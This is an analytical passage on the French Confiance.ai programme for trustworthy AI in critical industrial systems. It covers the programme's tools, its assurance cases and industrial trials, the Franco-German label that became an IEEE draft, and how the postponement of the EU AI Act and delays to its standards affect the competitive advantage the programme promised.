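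Large industrial companies buy in both markets. *Stratégies d'industrialisation de l'IA de confiance pour les applications industrielles critiques* (Mangeant, 2025) classifies uses of AI by how critical and how autonomous they are, with examples ranging from automatic handling of customer reviews to planning gas production to an autonomous aircraft. Mangeant, a former president of Confiance.ai, heads data and AI at Air Liquide. A company like Air Liquide could reasonably choose the cheapest adequate model to sort reviews and still demand extensive proof before letting AI control a plant.

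Manufacturers could also use cheap models with downloadable weights in critical products. They can keep one version unchanged and test it on their own hardware, which is harder with a cloud model that the supplier may update. They would still have to show that the training data suited the domain of use, which may be impossible for a general model from another company.

EY's €52 billion figure covers both kinds of demand. Its nine sectors include banking and insurance, where most failures cause financial losses rather than deaths. Neither ActuIA nor the ministry says how much of the total comes from those two sectors, or how much went to products that a regulator must approve before sale. Chiaroni's case for a commercial advantage depends mainly on those products.

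## What the research programme, the label and the AI Act have delivered

Confiance.ai completed its method and released its tools. The Franco-German label was due in 2023 but seems never to have appeared. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Manufacturers can produce better evidence than in 2021, but the Act does not yet require them to.

### The method and the tools

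The partners presented their results on 7 March 2024, six months before the programme ended. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) describes an engineering method that covers design through operation, with a catalogue of open-source components in nine groups. Most of the groups correspond to stages in a product's life, from managing data to installing and running the model. The others deal with robustness, explainability and uncertainty (an estimate of how likely the system's answer is to be wrong).

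This is close to the platform the founders promised in 2021, although a company still has to choose and assemble the parts it needs. The partners put the method online as a "digital common good" and hoped it would become a worldwide de facto standard. They also expected it to preserve French companies' technological lead, which is harder if a Korean carmaker can download the same tools. They promised lower development costs at the launch, but the results they announced in March 2024 include no figure for time or money saved.

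### How an assurance case works

The programme's techniques included the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property. Several industries already used it. IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance.AI Project* explains that it suits AI because engineers cannot yet rely on established practice and standards alone, so they have to set out their reasoning.

Take the runway camera again. The top claim might be that whenever the unit reports the runway's position, it is accurate to within two metres. Nobody can prove that directly, so the engineers break it into smaller claims:

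- The unit detects conditions outside its domain of use, such as fog, and stops reporting.
- The test images represent the whole domain.
- In tests on those images, the error stays within two metres.
- Small disturbances, such as sensor noise or a dirty lens, do not push the error over the limit.
- The processor on the aircraft gives the same answers as the computer in the laboratory, and gives them in time.

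They divide these claims again until a test, a calculation or a document can support each one. A mathematical bound of the kind Chiaroni cited could support the claim about sensor noise. A dirty lens probably changes the image too much for such a bound and would need its own tests. The claim about the processor needs measurements on the real hardware, which has to meet limits on size, weight, power and response time. According to IRT Saint Exupéry, engineers rely mainly on experiment to find a configuration that meets such limits.

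An assessor then has to check that each piece of evidence supports its claim, and that the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. The second check is easy to neglect. For example, everything in the list above could be true even if the camera had shifted on its mount and an accurate network was working from the wrong angle.

Doubts about the smaller claims also add up. If the top claim needs all five and the assessor is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the top claim, the assessor may need to be 99 per cent sure of each smaller claim. The method makes this visible, but it does not define how much evidence is enough.

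The researchers built assurance cases into Capella, a tool for modelling a system's design. If the supplier later changes the processor, its engineers should be able to find the claims that depended on the old one and keep the rest.

### Three industrial trials

The clearest figure comes from Air Liquide, which counts bottles automatically for its inventory. Rain, snow and darkness were causing errors, so the engineers used generative AI to remove droplets and snowflakes from the images and turn night scenes into day, rather than retraining the model. IRT SystemX reports precision above 98 per cent but not the rate before the change. In machine learning, precision normally means the share of detections that are correct, which leaves out any bottles the system missed. A wrong count is also a nuisance rather than a danger, so the trial provides little evidence about critical systems. Software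 that alters images would need much more evidence before it could be used in a cockpit.

Renault's trial fits Chiaroni's argument more closely, because a lack of trust was holding back a working technology. The company had already shown that AI could check the welds on vehicle frames, but its quality managers hesitated to use it where an operator did the checking, especially for critical welds. The partners evaluated the system's robustness, explainability and monitoring in the first end-to-end test of the evaluation method. IRT SystemX does not report whether the managers then changed their minds, which would have been the most useful result.

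Thales worked on detecting objects in aerial photographs. It added synthetic images to the training data, checked the algorithm and measured its performance against the method's trust scores. IRT SystemX calls the three cases initial steps towards industrial use and mentions no certified product in any of them.

All these results come from the programme's own partners. *La sécurité à l'heure de l'intelligence artificielle* (al-Aukla, 2024), a master's thesis from the Belgian university UCLouvain, is an outside study, but it cannot replace an audit of what the €45 million bought. It treats Confiance.ai as a defence initiative, though defence was only one of the programme's seven starting sectors, and it calls the programme's approaches innovative from the introduction onwards.

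### What came after the programme

The partners had planned a foundation to look after the tools. Instead, in 2025, companies, laboratories and start-ups set up the European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit with founders from Europe, Canada and Japan. IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI* presents the association as the standard-bearer of a "third way" for AI and of European autonomy.

Some of the work has reached the market. ActuIA lists compliance tools from Airbus Protect, Sopra Steria services that help companies put AI into production, and a specialised master's degree run by CentraleSupélec and IRT SystemX. It also announced a start-up that would sell software for governing AI components.

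Safenai fits that description. CEA's *SafenAI, a SaaS platform for industrial IA lifecycle governance* (2025) describes Safenai's product, Klarity, as the outcome of several years of research at the CEA and SystemX. Klarity monitors AI systems in use and checks their performance, robustness, data quality and possible biases. The CEA names no customers. It says that only 15 per cent of industrial AI projects reach implementation, and blames a lack of proof that they are safe and reliable. EY's 2021 study pointed to other causes as well.

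Chiaroni is Safenai's founder and chief executive. He used to direct the public programme and now sells software that came out of related research, so he has a commercial interest in the demand he predicted.

The research continues on a smaller scale. IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026) announced CSIA ("Trust in AI Systems"), a four-year project, on 26 June 2026. CSIA has nine partners, including Safenai, and is open to more. Confiance.ai had nearly fifty at its largest. Four of the nine companies that founded Confiance.ai have joined CSIA: Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales.

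CSIA will extend the method to generative AI and to hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with physical models or explicit rules. The ten or so test cases will include a chatbot that answers questions about past flights, a tool that helps air traffic controllers sequence arrivals and departures, and a system that proposes routes for ships. The older method needs work because a chatbot's domain of use is much harder to define and test. Engineers can list the conditions in which a camera must recognise a runway, but users can ask a chatbot almost anything.

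### The label that became a draft standard

On 10 October 2022 Confiance.ai and VDE agreed to create a Franco-German label by 2023. According to VDE's *Franco-German alliance develops label for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022), the label would make European industry more competitive and help companies apply the AI Act. The German side included Bosch, Siemens, SAP, BASF and the testing company TÜV SÜD. Chiaroni said the alliance's strength lay in a "common will to promote a vision of trustworthy and responsible AI". Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE predicted that only products with the label would ultimately succeed, and not just in Europe.

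VDE had already designed a label that, according to the OECD's *AI Trust Standard & Label*, covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Each of these is divided into criteria, then indicators, then things an assessor can observe. The assessor weights and combines the results into a rating from A to G, like the energy label on a refrigerator. This makes products easy to compare, but depending on the weights, a good result on one indicator can hide a bad one on another. An assurance case is stricter because a single false claim can invalidate the whole argument.

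No label appeared in 2023. In November 2024 the IEEE Standards Association (2024), part of a US-based professional body for engineers, published a joint specification with VDE, IRT SystemX and the French association Positive AI, but still called the label "upcoming". The partners then passed the specification to an IEEE working group, which approved a first draft standard on 22 April 2026. The draft gives a system seven separate scores and is meant to be the basis for a future rating service and certification programme. VDE offers its own specification, a quality seal called AIQ and a German standard for low-risk AI on its website, but no Franco-German label.

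A European project has thus moved to an international body, and users of the IEEE draft can choose criteria that suit their region's laws and values. This may help European companies sell abroad, but it gives them no special claim to the mark.

The joint specification did have one practical result. According to the IEEE Standards Association, the German initiative MISSION KI used it to develop its testing standards. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) describes the resulting voluntary quality standard and its online testing portal, where a company assesses its own system and receives a report on how far it meets the criteria. The standard is for AI below the Act's high-risk threshold, so it does little for critical systems, and it relies on the kind of self-assessment that Chiaroni and Pons distrusted.

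### The AI Act's new dates

The EU adopted the postponement on 8 July 2026 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment or education now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. CSIA's announcement, made less than two weeks before the vote, still gave the old date for products.

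The amendments also narrow the market for mandatory proof. A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Legislators explain that software used solely for convenience, automation or better performance has no safety function. They also moved machinery into the group of products, including aircraft and cars, that the Act regulates mainly through sector law. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. With automated manufacturing joining aircraft and cars in this group, most of the sectors Confiance.ai chose to start with are now largely outside the Act's own procedure.

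One change allows member states to let developers test AI in aircraft, vehicles and similar products in real conditions, under a national framework with safeguards. This should help developers gather evidence. For example, the makers of a driverless shuttle could use such tests to check their simulator.

### Missing standards

The EU postponed the rules largely because the standards, national authorities and assessment bodies were late. According to the newsletter adamleonsmith, CEN and CENELEC, the European organisations that write the standards, had limited resources, a large committee that had to agree, and several requirements that no existing standard covered. In October 2025 they decided to let late AI standards skip the final vote if the public consultation went well. They would then leave comments from the consultation for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN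 and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). A standard counts as harmonised only after the Commission reviews it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from that summer, still lists EN 18286 as not harmonised.

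EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, so complying with it does not show that a camera recognises runways. The standards on risk management and trustworthiness, which are closer to Chiaroni's idea of evidence, are still in development, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

The technical standards may not be precise enough when they arrive. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, interviewed experts on the committee and concluded that the main trustworthiness standard could largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. The drafters were keeping to general principles to avoid difficult value judgements. Gornet recommends standards for specific uses, which is close to Chiaroni's view that evidence is meaningful only within a defined domain. Gornet also found that large multinationals have too many seats and considerable influence. That could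 favour companies like Airbus and Thales, but also their largest foreign competitors.

### What delay does to a head start

Suppose a French maker of diagnostic software can meet the Act's requirements by August 2027 and its main rival needs another year. Under the old date, only the French company could have launched a new high-risk product in those twelve months. Under the new date, both companies are ready when the requirements take effect, and the French company has paid for its preparations a year earlier than its rival.

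The rival may gain even more time if it lawfully sells one unit of a system before the requirements apply. It can then keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption will be short for many software makers because they change their products often, but it rewards companies for launching early rather than for showing early that their systems meet the requirements.

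Aerospace suppliers lose less, because aviation law already requires approval before they can sell. A large manufacturer can also use the tools to reduce its own risks while it waits. Safenai is more exposed because a start-up has to pay its staff now, while some of its potential customers can put off buying compliance software until 2027 or 2028.

The delay also benefits the French companies. CSIA's partners are still adapting their method to the Act, and without finished standards they would have had to guess what assessors wanted. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* cites access to standards and guidelines as a reason for the new dates.

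### The case against the Act

Fortune (2023) reported on 30 June that more than 150 executives had signed a letter against the draft AI Act that the European Parliament had just adopted. The *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* warns that the draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty, both of which Chiaroni expected trusted AI to improve. The signatories objected above all to strict rules for foundation models (also called general-purpose models). They feared that compliance costs and liability would drive innovative companies and investors abroad and leave Europe less productive than the United States.

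Leaders of four of Confiance.ai's nine founding companies signed: the chief executives of Renault and Valeo and the chairmen of Airbus and Safran. A board member of both Airbus and Air Liquide signed too. Nobody signed for Thales, Naval Group, Atos or Sopra Steria. Other signatories included Cédric O, who had spoken as a minister at the launch of Confiance.ai, and the head of Siemens, which was a partner in the label.

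These signatures count against the idea that regulation would reward the programme's founders, but they do not show that the companies had turned against trusted AI. Renault can want proof that its weld inspection works and still object to rules for every large language model. In the letter, the signatories accept safety testing before release and ask for broad legal principles that an expert body would apply and update. They predict costs but do not estimate them. Legislators later gave general-purpose models their own, lighter rules, so the letter is also a poor guide to the effects of the final Act.

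### The reply from the trusted AI side

In February 2025, just before the AI Action Summit in Paris, twenty French AI figures published an article in the newspaper *La Tribune*. According to IRT SystemX's *Without trust, AI will remain an industrial mirage* (2025), they argued that industry will not adopt AI on a large scale without trust, and that France leads the world in trusted AI and should extend its lead. Chiaroni signed as head of Safenai, so he was still publicly supporting the idea after ChatGPT's release and the adoption of the Act. Pons, Mangeant and Labrogère also signed, as did specialists from Thales, Naval Group, Sopra Steria and Airbus Protect.

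The summary concerns trust and does not mention the AI Act. In IRT SystemX's announcement, Sana Tmar, who leads CSIA, argues for regulation more directly, calling European rules a key driver of reliable and competitive technology. This is plausible, because when the rules are clear, a supplier knows what evidence to prepare and can use much of it for customers across the EU, and a cautious buyer can compare offers on a common basis.

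But the rules have to be clear, and in the July 2026 regulation the European Union acknowledged that late standards and assessment arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This partly supports the 2023 letter's complaint about costs, though its signatories blamed strict rules rather than delays. Positions also differed within companies. Airbus's chairman signed the letter against the draft Act, while an innovation manager at its subsidiary Airbus Protect, which sells compliance tools, signed the article in *La Tribune*.
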